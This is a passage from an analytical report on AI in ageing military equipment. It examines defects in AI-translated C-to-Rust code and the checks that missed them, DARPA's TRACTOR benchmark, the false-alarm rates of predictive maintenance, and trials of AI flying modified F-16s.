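| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | at least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | at least 75% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | – |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | at most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
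| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | no record | – |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | no record | 91% |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | no record | – |

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of these, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect.

VERT shows that proof, like testing, can pass defective code. Its records show that 21 of its defective functions passed a model checker, a tool that explores a program's possible states mathematically. But the released script ran the Rust on the number 12 and a copy of the C on 0 or 1, so it never reached the line that compared them. One function that passed should calculate hexagonal numbers, but for an input of 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9.

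Other checks looked at only part of the output. SACTOR's check read the exit code that a test program returns when it finishes, but one test program printed a failure and still returned the code for success. RustMap's check ran a compression program's output through a recovery tool before comparing it, but ordinary decompression software rejected every file the program made.

Checks that compared the whole output did well, and FLOURINE's had rejected every defective file that Hassnain found. Some of the remedy therefore takes little effort. Developers should compare all the outputs, use inputs that the repair process has not seen, and confirm that the comparison runs.

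Hassnain's tests also have gaps, and caught only 20 per cent of the bugs planted in C2SaferRust's starting code. Hassnain could not dismiss 935 of the missed bugs as harmless, and 619 of those were in code that the test inputs never ran. The true number of defects is therefore probably higher than 160.

The sample includes only the eleven teams that published enough for someone to check their work, and some of their translations came from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. The results therefore don't give an error rate for today's best systems. An AI assistant also decided which differences counted as defects. An author independently labelled only 12 cases and disagreed with the assistant about whether to count two of them. But every counted defect comes with an input that reproduces it, so anyone who doubts the classification can run both programs on that input.

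### How 775,475,992 became 337

One of FLOURINE's defective files contains a function that packs four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, into one 32-bit number. The bytes act like the digits of a decimal number, except that each place is worth 256 times the one before it instead of ten times. The C does this in one line: `o1 | (o2 << 8) | (o3 << 16) | (o4 << 24)`. `<< 8` moves a number's bits eight places to the left, which multiplies it by 256, and `|` combines the results. C widens each byte to a larger integer before moving it, so the result fits.

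With the inputs 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C calculates:

24 + (211 × 256) + (56 × 65,536) + (46 × 16,777,216) = 775,475,992

The Rust version takes five lines:

- `let o1 = o1 as u32;` widens the first byte to 32 bits. This is correct, and the value is still 24.
- `let o2 = o2.wrapping_shl(8) as u32;` moves the second byte's bits first and widens it afterwards. On an eight-bit number, `wrapping_shl` divides the requested distance by eight and moves the bits only by the remainder. Eight divided by eight leaves no remainder, so the value stays at 211.
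- `let o3 = o3.wrapping_shl(16) as u32;` has the same fault. Sixteen also leaves no remainder, and the value stays at 56.
- `let o4 = o4.wrapping_shl(24) as u32;` leaves the fourth byte at 46 for the same reason.
- The last line adds the four values with `wrapping_add`, and 24 + 211 + 56 + 46 = 337.

The fix is to widen each byte before shifting it, as in `(o2 as u32) << 8`. Rust's compiler accepts the faulty version because every operation in it is legal and memory-safe. Memory safety improves security, but it does not guarantee that a calculation is correct.

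Almost any test would expose this error, because the two versions agree only when the last three bytes are zero. FLOURINE's own check caught it in the model's first attempt and passed a later one, but the researchers released the failed version. The same mix-up affected 20 of the 286 files that Hassnain tested. For a military buyer, this means testing the exact file that will go on the equipment, because a good result for another version doesn't show that this one works.

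### DARPA's benchmark

According to DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's long-lived systems depend disproportionately on languages like C. The agency's TRACTOR programme, short for Translating All C to Rust, aims to automate the translation. DARPA's *TRACTOR* sets the goal of producing code that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's work. Six teams began work in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates them independently.

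Okhravi and colleagues, who built the laboratory's benchmark, use four measures. The most important is functional correctness, which requires the Rust translation to reproduce the C program's printed output, error messages and return code. A translated library must also return the same data.

For safety, the laboratory counts the operations that require `unsafe`, a Rust keyword that permits actions the compiler cannot check, and looks at how the translation handles undefined behaviour. Performance covers translation speed and the new program's running time and memory use. The fourth measure, idiomaticity, is whether the code looks like an experienced Rust programmer wrote it. It combines automatic warnings with human scores from one to five in six areas.

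People have to read the code because automatic counts can mislead. In one team's translation, an unsafe wrapper was supposed to call a safe function but instead did all the work itself and never called it.

The teams receive some test cases six months before an evaluation, and the laboratory keeps others hidden so that nobody can tune a translator to them. However, Okhravi and colleagues say that their measure does not prove equivalence and is only as good as the tests' coverage.

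The laboratory publishes the teams' results separately from the benchmark. After the first small tests, Wallach thought it was "too early" to name winners or losers. Farrukh and colleagues later ran their own translator on 13 of the hardest programs, and it passed 9. They say this result is within the range of the six teams' systems, so at least one team did no better than about 70 per cent.

Intel, one of the six, has published its own results. Arvinte and Cornelius report that its translator passed every test on 75 of 80 benchmark projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on 70 with GPT-5.4. The models received test results while they translated, so these scores are weaker evidence than scores on hidden tests would be. Without that feedback, the scores were 73 and 63.

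Intel also translated about 112,000 lines of libgit2, a library for the version-control program Git, and deliberately used no tests during the translation. The Rust compiled without any `unsafe` code, but it did not behave like the original. One command crashed immediately, and the model had left several file functions as empty stubs. Repairs took eight hours of a developer's time and about $6.50 in model fees, after which that command gave the same results as the original on one large repository. It is encouraging that the repairs took so little time and money, but this result doesn't show that the rest of the library is correct.

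In the best published result on the benchmark, Schesch and Ernst report that their translator ACTOR passed the hidden tests on 325 of 338 cases, compared with 204 for C2Rust, an older tool that works by fixed rules. But 128 of the cases are different builds of one digital-signature program, and C2Rust failed all of them. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR 197, though less of ACTOR's code was unsafe.

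Hassnain's re-test also found defects in 26 of the ACTOR translations that had passed the hidden tests. Fourteen differed from the C code only in how they read numbers, but nine crashed on missing items or on text in an unexpected encoding. Schesch and Ernst themselves call hidden tests an "imperfect proxy" for correctness.

### What this leaves open for weapons

A crash on badly formed input, which is a nuisance in a desktop program, could be much worse in a weapon that receives damaged messages over a jammed radio link. Tests for military code should therefore include many such messages.

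Weapons software also contains much that these studies leave out. The TRACTOR test batteries released so far exclude concurrency, in which several parts of a program run at once, and assembly code embedded in C. Arvinte and Cornelius say that any call to assembly or a low-level hardware library rules out a fully safe translation. Some processors may not have a Rust compiler.

TRACTOR measures running time, but a weapon's computer must meet its deadline every time. A program that usually responds in two milliseconds but occasionally takes fifty can have a good average and still be unusable. Rust suits this work better than Java because it has no garbage collector, a process that clears unused memory and can pause a program at awkward moments. Ironproof's formulas contain no measure of time, so its proofs cannot show that a program meets its deadlines.

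Small numerical differences may matter more in a weapon too. For some systems, Hassnain treated two decimal results as equal if they differed by less than about one part in a million. That is sensible for a single calculation, but a guidance program may feed each result into the next calculation thousands of times, and the differences could grow.

Engineers can connect the old and new computers to a test rig that sends both the same simulated sensor signals, then compare their outputs and their slowest response times. This tests timing and hardware, but only in the situations somebody thought to simulate. For small, self-contained pieces of code, such as the check that stops a control surface from moving too far, a solver could also prove that the old and new versions behave the same.

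The Missile Defense Agency's demand for code that "operates identically" therefore goes well beyond anything shown in published research. The agency could ask bidders what share of planted bugs their tests catch, and how the old and new programs' slowest response times compare on the hardware that will run them.

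## Does AI help keep ageing equipment in working order?

The best-known use of AI in maintaining old equipment is predictive maintenance, in which a computer estimates which parts will soon fail so that mechanics can repair or replace them first. The US military services credit it with preventing accidents and avoiding hundreds of millions of dollars in costs, but they have little evidence that it has made whole fleets more ready for use.

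### From sensor reading to repair order

When mechanics can't predict when a part will fail, they either wait for it to break or replace it on a schedule. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) gives the example of a tyre that mechanics change every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. They may throw away a good tyre this way, but waiting for it to fail risks a burst at speed. With predictive maintenance, they use evidence about the individual tyre to choose a better time to replace it.

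Sensors on a helicopter gearbox might record vibration and temperature. After a flight, a mechanic copies the readings to a portable computer, and software compares them with records from other gearboxes. A simple program flags readings outside the normal range. A learned model uses past failures to identify which combinations of vibration, temperature and flying hours tend to precede a breakdown, and estimates the chance that this gearbox will fail in, say, its next 50 flying hours.

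Engineers also choose a threshold, the estimated risk at which the program raises an alarm. The alarm prompts a mechanic to inspect the gearbox or order a new one. The mechanic's findings should go back into the records so that engineers can correct the model. Predictive maintenance doesn't always involve AI, as GAO points out, so good results from it don't necessarily show that AI helps.

Predicting failures on old platforms is difficult because many have few sensors. The Air Force fills the gap with historical data, but repair records might show only how long a type of pump usually lasts, such as 2,000 hours, and not whether a particular pump is running hot. Records can also be wrong. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their flying hours to meet training requirements, which makes parts look more worn than they are. If mechanics have always replaced a critical part early,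 the records will contain few failures for a model to learn from.

Collecting the data can be difficult even where sensors exist. Army aviation units did not have enough portable computers to copy it, and officials had no replacement for the obsolete memory cards that some aircraft use. The Navy increased some sensor readings from one an hour to one a second, but its ships have limited bandwidth for sending them ashore. The services also listed digitising maintenance manuals as an unsolved problem.

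### Why most alarms can be false

In an invented example, an air force monitors 1,000 pumps, 20 of which are about to fail. Its model catches 80 per cent of the failing pumps and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

- Of the 20 failing pumps, 16 raise an alarm and 4 do not.
- Of the 980 healthy pumps, 49 also raise an alarm.
- Mechanics therefore receive 65 alarms, of which 16 are right, or about one in four.

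Most of the alarms are false because healthy pumps outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1. The share of alarms that are false rises as failures become rarer. If only 2 of the 1,000 pumps were about to fail, the same model would raise about 50 false alarms and one or two true ones.

The model can still be worth using. Mechanics respond to about four alarms for each failure they prevent, so responding is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about four times as much as a response. A ten-minute inspection is clearly worthwhile when a failed pump could bring down a helicopter. But if mechanics replaced a $50,000 pump at every alarm to avoid breakdowns that cost $100,000 each, they would spend $3.25 million to avoid $1.6 million of damage.

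Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the model will then miss more failures. With a higher threshold, it might catch 60 per cent of the failing pumps and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest. That gives 12 true alarms and about 10 false ones, but the model misses 8 failing pumps instead of 4. The higher threshold may suit a pump that is scarce and fails harmlessly, while the lower one may be better for a pump that keeps an aircraft in the air. Mechanics cannot safely abandon their scheduled inspections even with the lower threshold, because the model would still miss 4 failing pumps.

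GAO repeats one airline's claim that more than 95 per cent of its maintenance prompts are valid. The model in the example could match that while still catching 16 failing pumps only if it flagged none of the 980 healthy pumps, because a single false alarm would mean that 16 of 17 alarms were right, which is 94 per cent. A model could also reach 95 per cent by raising an alarm only in the most obvious cases, so the figure means little without the share of failures the model missed.

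### What the services have measured

Individual successes can be impressive. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and the commander in charge said the warning may have saved two lives. The Navy estimates that replacing parts such as cracked bearings early prevented 29 emergency landings by its H-1 helicopters. The Army says predictive maintenance on Black Hawk helicopters avoided $215 million in costs over six years.

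Avoided costs are estimates, because nobody can observe breakdowns that didn't happen. A fall in recorded incidents is better evidence. On the Navy's F/A-18 fighters and related aircraft, cases of pilots being impaired by problems such as lack of oxygen rose from 13 in fiscal 2010 to 165 in fiscal 2017. The Navy says cases fell by about 80 per cent after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019, although other safety measures may have contributed.

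The Marine Corps reported that 18 months of predictive maintenance cut repair hours on its amphibious assault vehicles by 69 per cent and time out of service by 32 per cent, but availability rose by only 6 per cent. Predictive maintenance can therefore save a lot of labour while only slightly increasing the number of vehicles ready for use.

Army aviation officials told GAO they lacked the measurements and historical data to show that predictive maintenance had caused any improvement in readiness. The services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations by January 2026, according to GAO's tracking. The Navy now measures results such as repair hours per flying hour. The Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force had not finished their plans for measuring results, more than 20 years after the Pentagon first told them to adopt predictive maintenance.

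The Army credits predictive maintenance with a 23 per cent cut in parts costs for its Chinook helicopters, but fleet-wide readiness figures are discouraging. Maurer (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Military Readiness* that the CH-47F Chinook missed its mission capable goal in every year from fiscal 2015 to 2024. The C-130J transport aircraft met its goal in one of those ten years, and the B-2 bomber in four.

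Readiness might have been lower without the predictions, so these figures do not prove that the predictions failed. Officials blamed some of the problems on shortages of trained staff, and only two technicians are qualified to do one type of B-2 maintenance. Outsiders can no longer track readiness for some aircraft. The KC-46A tanker had a mission capable rate of 62 per cent in 2024, but the Air Force has declined to give the figure since 2025, according to Defense Daily's *No Word on Whether KC-46 MC Rates Have Improved Since 2024*.

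### PANDA and HercFusion

The Air Force's official tool for predictive maintenance is PANDA, short for Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, which it developed with the company C3.ai. By 2023, maintenance teams for 16 types of aircraft were using it. Hardin writes in *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*, an Air Force announcement, that PANDA "routinely generates" more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts.

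The announcement does not give the period in which PANDA produces those 30,000 alerts, or the share that were correct. About 22,600 of them would be false if PANDA were only as accurate as the hypothetical model above, and no more than 1,500 if it matched the rate the airline claims.

The Air Force has raised the ceiling of its contract with C3.ai from $100 million to $450 million, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Air Force $450M AI Contract*, which says the work could improve aircraft availability by up to 25 per cent. That gain is still a hope, and the Air Force has no result to match it. *PANDA*, a page from the Air Force's life cycle management centre (AFLCMC), lists an end to unplanned disruptions from breakdowns as a benefit, but a model that misses some failures cannot prevent all such disruptions.

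HercFusion, a Lockheed Martin product for the C-130J, can analyse data from more than 600 sensors and forecast failures early enough for maintainers to put spares in place, according to Shephard's *How deepening AI usage can boost efficiency and maximise effects for forces*. This describes what the product is supposed to do and is not an independent measurement of how often its forecasts are right.

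Three years after PANDA became the official system, Air Force officials still described most of their AI maintenance work as experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). The service regularly uses prediction software for the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130, and it plans to add the F100 fighter engine. It is still testing tools for the F-16 that identify the parts most likely to ground the jet. The B-52 bomber should get AI maintenance tools within a year, although Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who manages the bomber programmes, called the work "very difficult to do in practice".

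### When nobody can act on the alarm

Correctly predicting that a part will fail helps only if a spare is available. The Air Force began predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker with components that it had in good supply, but after three years it had run out of replacements for them. Replacing parts before they break uses up spares sooner, at least at first.

Supply rules can also make it hard to replace parts early. Units normally have to hand in a broken part before they receive a new one, but a part that software predicts will fail next month still works. The Air Force and Navy had to arrange exceptions for their trials.

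Mechanics may also ignore the alarms. In the Navy's first demonstration aboard a ship, the crew did not act on them, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. More of the crew responded in a second trial, after engineers had corrected the algorithms and then coached the crew. The order seems important, since coaching the crew to trust a faulty model would have made things worse.

A unit that saves maintenance time could lose mechanics, because the services use recorded maintenance hours to decide how many a unit needs. An Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting the schedule for tasks such as oil changes. The Army had to exempt it from staff cuts so that its mechanics could use the time on other repairs.

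### Obsolete parts

AI may also help with parts that have become hard to buy. Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for equipment readiness, said in May 2026 that a tool called Monument identifies which shortages reduce readiness most. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that his department is developing another AI tool to find companies that can supply the missing parts. Air Force officials are interested in using language models to search supply records for parts that have only one supplier.

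So far, no one has published a count of the parts these tools have found or the aircraft they have helped return to service. Better searching will help most when a suitable supplier exists that the Pentagon doesn't know about, and less when factories are already at their limit. Military Times reports that a Lockheed Martin study found 48 F-35 parts that suppliers could not make enough of. Kelleher said the Pentagon lacks the workers to do the maintenance it has planned, and that this shortage has no short-term fix.

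### Sixty systems for one missile

The Minuteman III nuclear missile entered service in 1970, and the Air Force must keep 400 ready to launch. A GAO review cited in TechRadar's *US Air Force wants AI help to keep its Minuteman III nukes* found that extending the missile's service to 2050 is feasible but carries significant risks.

Engineers who maintain the Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missile may have to search about 60 disconnected data systems, from shared networks to local hard drives, to find out when a part needs replacing. On 24 July 2026 the Air Force asked companies for an AI agent that could draw on all of these systems through a single interface, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). The agent would collect design drawings, maintenance data and other records in close to real time.

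Earlier attempts to join up the missile's data failed "due to a range of challenges", which the notice does not explain. Language models may have a better chance because they can read records in many formats, but they cannot settle which record is right. If one system dates a part's overhaul to 2009 and another to 2019, the interface should show the engineer both dates and their sources. Showing only the later date could leave a worn part in the missile.

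The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* is only market research and commits no money, according to its summary. It gives AI no role in launching or operating the missiles. The first phase would cover only sensitive but unclassified data, though secret material could follow later. The Air Force wants the AI agent to reduce manual work by a "measurable amount", which it would negotiate with the winning company. A target for reducing wrong or missing records would be at least as useful.

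### Wrong answers from a manual

The team that manages the KC-46 tanker already uses AI to review documents for airworthiness evaluations and flag anomalies for engineers. DefenseScoop reports that the team is also considering combining maintenance data with the aircraft's manuals so that mechanics can find faults more easily. Brigadier General William Ottati, who oversees the Air Force's transport and tanker programmes, said he asks companies what sources their tools rely on, because "if you're using bad data, you're going to get bad answers."

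A tool can also give a bad answer from good data. Suppose a manual says to fasten a bolt less tightly on later aircraft than on early ones. A mechanic working on a later aircraft asks a language model how tight the bolt should be, and the model gives a clear, confident answer with the value for early aircraft. The mechanic then overtightens the bolt, which may crack months later.

A wrong bolt setting is more dangerous than most false alarms, which usually lead to an unnecessary inspection. It damages a sound aircraft, and the repair record will show the job as done. Maintenance mistakes are already a serious cause of accidents. GAO found that improper maintenance contributed to 49 per cent of serious accidents involving Army and Marine Corps tactical vehicles between fiscal 2010 and 2019.

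A safer tool would prompt the mechanic for the aircraft's serial number, open the current page of the approved manual and let the mechanic read the value there. If it could not find the page, it would give no value. Buyers could test it by asking questions whose answers differ between versions of the aircraft and counting how often it opens the wrong page.

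## What changes when AI is built into an old aircraft, ship or vehicle?

Building AI into an old aircraft, ship or vehicle changes what the machine can do, whereas translating its code should leave it working as before. Engineers have to find room for a new computer, connect it to decades-old electronics and keep its mistakes from endangering the crew. Recent trials, most of them on American F-16s, show that this is possible, but very few measured whether the modified machine does its job better than the original.

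### Connecting AI to old electronics

An AI program needs readings from the machine's sensors. On an older aircraft, most of these travel over a data bus, a shared cable that links the electronic boxes. The F-16's bus follows MIL-STD-1553, a military standard from the 1970s, and carries one million bits a second. One box controls when the others send data. Each 20-bit word carries 16 bits of data and 4 bits for timing and an error check.

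That is fast enough to send a target's position but not an image. An infrared image of 640 by 512 points, with 8 bits for each point, would fill 163,840 words and take more than three seconds to send, even if no other device used the bus. Ten words describing where a target is and how it is moving would take about a fifth of a millisecond.

Designers can therefore process the image beside the sensor and send only the result over the bus, or run a faster cable from the sensor to the AI computer. When the US Air Force sought a new radar for the X-62A, a research aircraft, it wanted direct access to the raw data. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), this data would go to an "autonomy enclave", where machine learning could process it and control the radar. The Air Force is also working on the F-16's bus. Shift5 (2025) announced a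 contract worth up to $9.9 million to develop upgrade prototypes by 2027.

Engineers also need the old documents that define each message. A data word containing 5,000 might stand for an altitude of 20,000 feet if the original designers counted in steps of four feet. Someone who assumed one-foot steps would give the AI an altitude of 5,000 feet. Delays also cause errors. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of 500 metres a second, data that is a fifth of a second old will be wrong by 100 metres about the distance between them.

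The new computer can go in a separate box, which leaves the old software unchanged, or it can replace the old computer. Either way, it needs space, power and cooling. In *Autonomous AI acceleration requires hardware design to evolve*, Thompson (2026) warns that AI programs can suddenly need much more computing power, so hardware built for average use may overheat. He argues that promising prototypes fail to reach the field because of inflexible hardware, and rarely because of software. Thompson works for a hardware supplier, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the limits are real. The Air Force required the X-62A's radar to be air-cooled, weigh under 200 pounds and start up in under two minutes.

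### A new computer for the F-16

The US Air Force plans to replace the F-16's mission computer. In May 2026 it published a notice, *USAF F-16 Next-Generation Mission Compute (NGMC) Upgrade for Combat Capabilities* (2026), asking companies what they could offer for the Block 40, 42, 50 and 52 versions. The new computer must fit in the same space, use the existing wiring where possible and run the old operational flight program.

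Reusing that program spares the Air Force from rewriting about six million lines of code, a 2017 figure in TechRadar's *USAF will upgrade F-16s' computers to keep venerable Falcon fighters flying*. Engineers still need to test whether the program works as it did before, because old code can behave differently on a new processor. For example, one routine may always have finished before another only because the second ran slowly. On a faster processor, the order could change.

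A primary goal is to run flight-safety software and mission software on physically separate hardware. Aviation engineers grade software from A to E by the harm its failure could do to the aircraft. A failure at level A could be catastrophic, while one at level E would not affect safety. The Air Force places the F-16's safety-critical computing at level C and its mission computing at level E.

If mission software, such as a new AI model, shared a processor with safety software, engineers would have to show that it could never take time or memory that the safety software needs. Separate processors make this much easier to show, although they can add weight and heat. The Air Force will consider a shared design only if the company justifies it with an analysis that includes the lifetime cost of certifying and maintaining it.

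A gateway would control what passes between the mission side and the safety side. Suppose an AI program on the mission side requests a turn towards a target. The gateway could reject a badly formed request, and software on the safety side could block a turn that would overstress the aircraft. If the AI program crashed, the pilot could keep flying.

Separation does not make the AI's answers correct. The grades concern the safety of the aircraft, so software that mistakes a friendly jet for an enemy could be graded level E and still get someone killed. The boundary between safety and mission functions can also be unclear, because pilots rely on what their displays show. *美認F-16任務電腦老化要升級 涵蓋全球客戶國軍未來可選購*, by the Taiwanese reporter 吳, links the current mission computer to a crash in early 2026 in which the pilot became disoriented. The article gives the incident one sentence and no evidence, so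 it is only a reason to ask whether the computer played a part.

Little of the notice concerns AI. Companies have to explain how they would add storage, graphics processors (chips that suit AI) and other AI hardware over the years. As TechRadar points out, this is a request for spare capacity, and the Air Force has not published any task for the AI. The detailed requirements are in an attachment that only approved companies can read.

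Spare computing capacity tends to get used up. In 2016 the US Air Force chose an F-16 computer upgrade with more than twice the processing power and 40 times the memory of the existing computer, according to Raytheon's *F-16 Mission Computer for USAF*. The Air Force expected to start installing it in 2022 or 2023. Public records do not show which jets now have the upgrade, but by 2026 the Air Force was already asking for a successor.

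The project is still at an early stage. Companies had booked all 24 private meetings with the programme team by 24 September 2026, but the Air Force had not yet asked for proposals. In late October, the number of aircraft, the cost and the installation schedule were undecided, according to Báo Mới's *Quân sự thế giới hôm nay (25-10)*, a Vietnamese news summary.

### AI that interprets sensor data

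The least intrusive use of onboard AI is to help a crew understand what their sensors pick up. Under their AUKUS defence partnership, Australia, Britain and the United States have developed such software for the P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. The P-8A drops sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines and radio the sound back. The software lets each country process data from the others' sonobuoys as well as its own, according to Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024). At the time, the United States had 120 of these aircraft, Australia 12 and Britain nine.

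The partners first used the AI algorithms on an Australian P-8A during the Talisman Sabre exercise in July 2025. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), Wing Commander Conroy called AI "a helper, not a decider" and said the operators were always in control. The department's *Capability achievements* says the algorithms let forces find and identify submarines more quickly than human operators could alone.

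The department makes a claim about the unmodified system, which is more than most trials offer, but it gives no times or count of false contacts. A program could save the crew several minutes when the contact is a real submarine, then waste an hour of their time when it mistakes a whale for one. The P-8A is also a fairly modern aircraft, so the exercise is little guide to how hard it would be to fit the same software to an older one.

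Aegis is the US Navy's long-serving system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), published by its maker, Lockheed Martin, describes a way to change how Aegis interprets radar data without a full software update. After a mission, the crew's data goes to the company's AI centre ashore, where specialists use it to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The ship then receives a new file of weights. Lockheed Martin says this takes hours, compared with weeks when specialists did the work by hand.

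A very simple invented model shows what changing a weight can do. It multiplies an object's speed in metres per second by a weight of 0.02 and raises an alert if the result is at least 1. A drone flying at 30 metres per second scores 0.6, so the model raises no alert. Engineers then train the model on recordings of such drones, which raises the weight to 0.04. The drone now scores 1.2 and sets off an alert, but so does a duck flying at 26 metres per second, which scores 1.04.

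The update in this example changes the model's weights but no code, so a code review would find nothing new. Engineers would have to test the new weights on recordings of drones, birds, friendly aircraft and bad weather to find out what else had changed. Lockheed Martin says that it has automated the testing and that the software keeps the same certified base, but it publishes no detection or false-alarm rates from before and after an update. The figures therefore show that updates arrive sooner, but not whether Aegis detects drones better.

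The company is also developing a kit to do this processing aboard ship, so that Aegis could learn in almost real time. That would help against an enemy who changes tactics quickly, but it would leave less time to test each set of weights. Two ships whose systems had learned from different data might also begin to classify the same object differently.

### From an infrared sensor to an intercept

In April 2026 the US Air Force Test Pilot School let AI act on sensor data. It used the X-62A, a modified F-16D that first flew in its research configuration in 1992, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA to Receive Raytheon's PhantomStrike Radar* (2025). The aircraft carried a Legion Pod, which finds other aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a T-38 training jet and sent the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38.

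The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). People remained involved in the missions, and an Air Force photograph shows the school's director of research and a squadron commander leaving for one. The two organisations have not published how often the crew took over.

The trial, called HAVE HEAT, removed two kinds of help that the AI had received in the X-62A's earlier mock dogfights. In those tests, the two jets exchanged data directly throughout, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*. An enemy aircraft would not send its position. Human operators also locked on to the targets in the earlier tests, whereas the AI did this itself in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

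It is less clear how much of the sensing the AI did. Lockheed Martin says that the pod tracked the T-38 and that the agent used the resulting "targeting information". The pod's own software may therefore have done the difficult work of distinguishing the jet from the sky behind it. The AI would then have chosen a target and flown towards it, which is easier than interpreting raw infrared images.

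The number 27 is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded, an agent that normally fails one time in ten would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing 27 in a row. A trial of this size therefore cannot show that the agent is reliable enough for combat. No one has reported that the trial included decoys, bad weather or other aircraft nearby, any of which could confuse an infrared sensor.

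The Air Force expected to finish installing the X-62A's new PhantomStrike radar and complete some limited flight tests by the end of 2026. More elaborate tests should follow in early 2027. Researchers could use the radar and the infrared pod together to test whether the AI can handle conflicting data from the two sensors.

### AI that flies the aircraft

AI flew the X-62A well before it could use a real sensor. The first AI flights were in December 2022, and a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. Safety pilots were aboard during the 21 test flights, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, according to SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight*. Copp (2024) reported in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the front seat during another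 mock fight in May 2024.

Of these trials, the dogfights come closest to comparing AI with a human pilot in a similar aircraft. The Air Force judged the two about even. In an earlier simulator contest, AI beat human pilots five times out of five, but it did not have to follow the same safety rules. In real flights, AI must follow those rules and cope with imperfect controls and weather, so simulator victories are a poor guide to how it will perform.

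A later trial, HAVE REMY, tested whether AI could evade missiles. Engineers trained agents in randomly varied simulations and chose the best performers for real flights, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. Pilots took off in the X-62A, handed control to the AI using a tablet and stood by to take over. Lockheed Martin announced on 23 February 2026 that the flights were successful, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*.

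The missiles were simulated, the only sensible choice with people aboard, so the result depends on how well the simulation represents a real missile. A useful report would have compared how often the AI and an experienced pilot escaped from the same simulated shots.

The X-62A is also unusual because its flight computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft, which makes it easier to give an AI program control than it would be on a normal fighter. The VENOM programme (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) is more relevant to old fleets because it starts with standard F-16s. The Air Force and DARPA are modifying six.

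Engineers connected a kit to the F-16's flight controls and mission systems without changing the jet's core software (DARPA, 2026). A computer already moves the F-16's control surfaces, but the pilot sets the thrust by hand, so the team had to add an auto-throttle (King, *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*). The pilot can flip a switch to pass control to the AI or take it back. The hardware should also prevent the AI from exceeding the aircraft's limits (The Aviationist, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, 2026).

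If the AI is in an add-on kit that leaves the core software alone, engineers do not have to prove again that all the old functions work, only that the kit cannot interfere with them. They could also remove the kit if the experiment failed. But the AI can use only the data and controls that the interface provides.

Converting F-16s to fly under AI control was slow. The first three jets arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in April 2024, and two years of modification, simulation and ground tests followed. The modified F-16s began flying in June 2026, and an AI agent controlled one in July while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). The laboratory calls the tests successful but publishes no measure of how well the AI flew.

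VENOM uses six F-16s to test software that may later control new uncrewed aircraft. It does not aim to put AI pilots in the F-16 fleet, and the test jets will always have a pilot aboard. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat. The next step is to test several AI agents and then several aircraft together, including in fights beyond visual range.

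Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Test Pilot School also tested software limits on the X-62A. In HAVE HOLIDAYS, which ran alongside the infrared trial, the school installed another company's agent and tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users had set. Such rules are a form of run-time assurance and would let the school try new agents without relying on each one to behave safely.

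### Automatic does not always mean AI

Some old aircraft fly themselves without using machine learning. The Air Force has modified the flight control computers of its older F-16s to work with a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The supplier had to add digital equipment without changing the computer's existing functions or connections, according to the US Air Force's *F-16 Hybrid Flight Control Computer (HFLCC)*. The collision-avoidance system follows rules written by people, so engineers can state exactly when it should act.

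The QF-16 is an old F-16 that flies without anyone aboard so that crews can practise shooting at it. Operators control it remotely, and it can do its job without AI. China has also converted retired 1950s J-6 fighters into drones. An ordinary autopilot can fly such a jet along a planned route to a fixed point, so the absence of a pilot doesn't show that the jet uses AI. Software that recognises a target in a camera image or chooses a new route when something unexpected happens would be better evidence.

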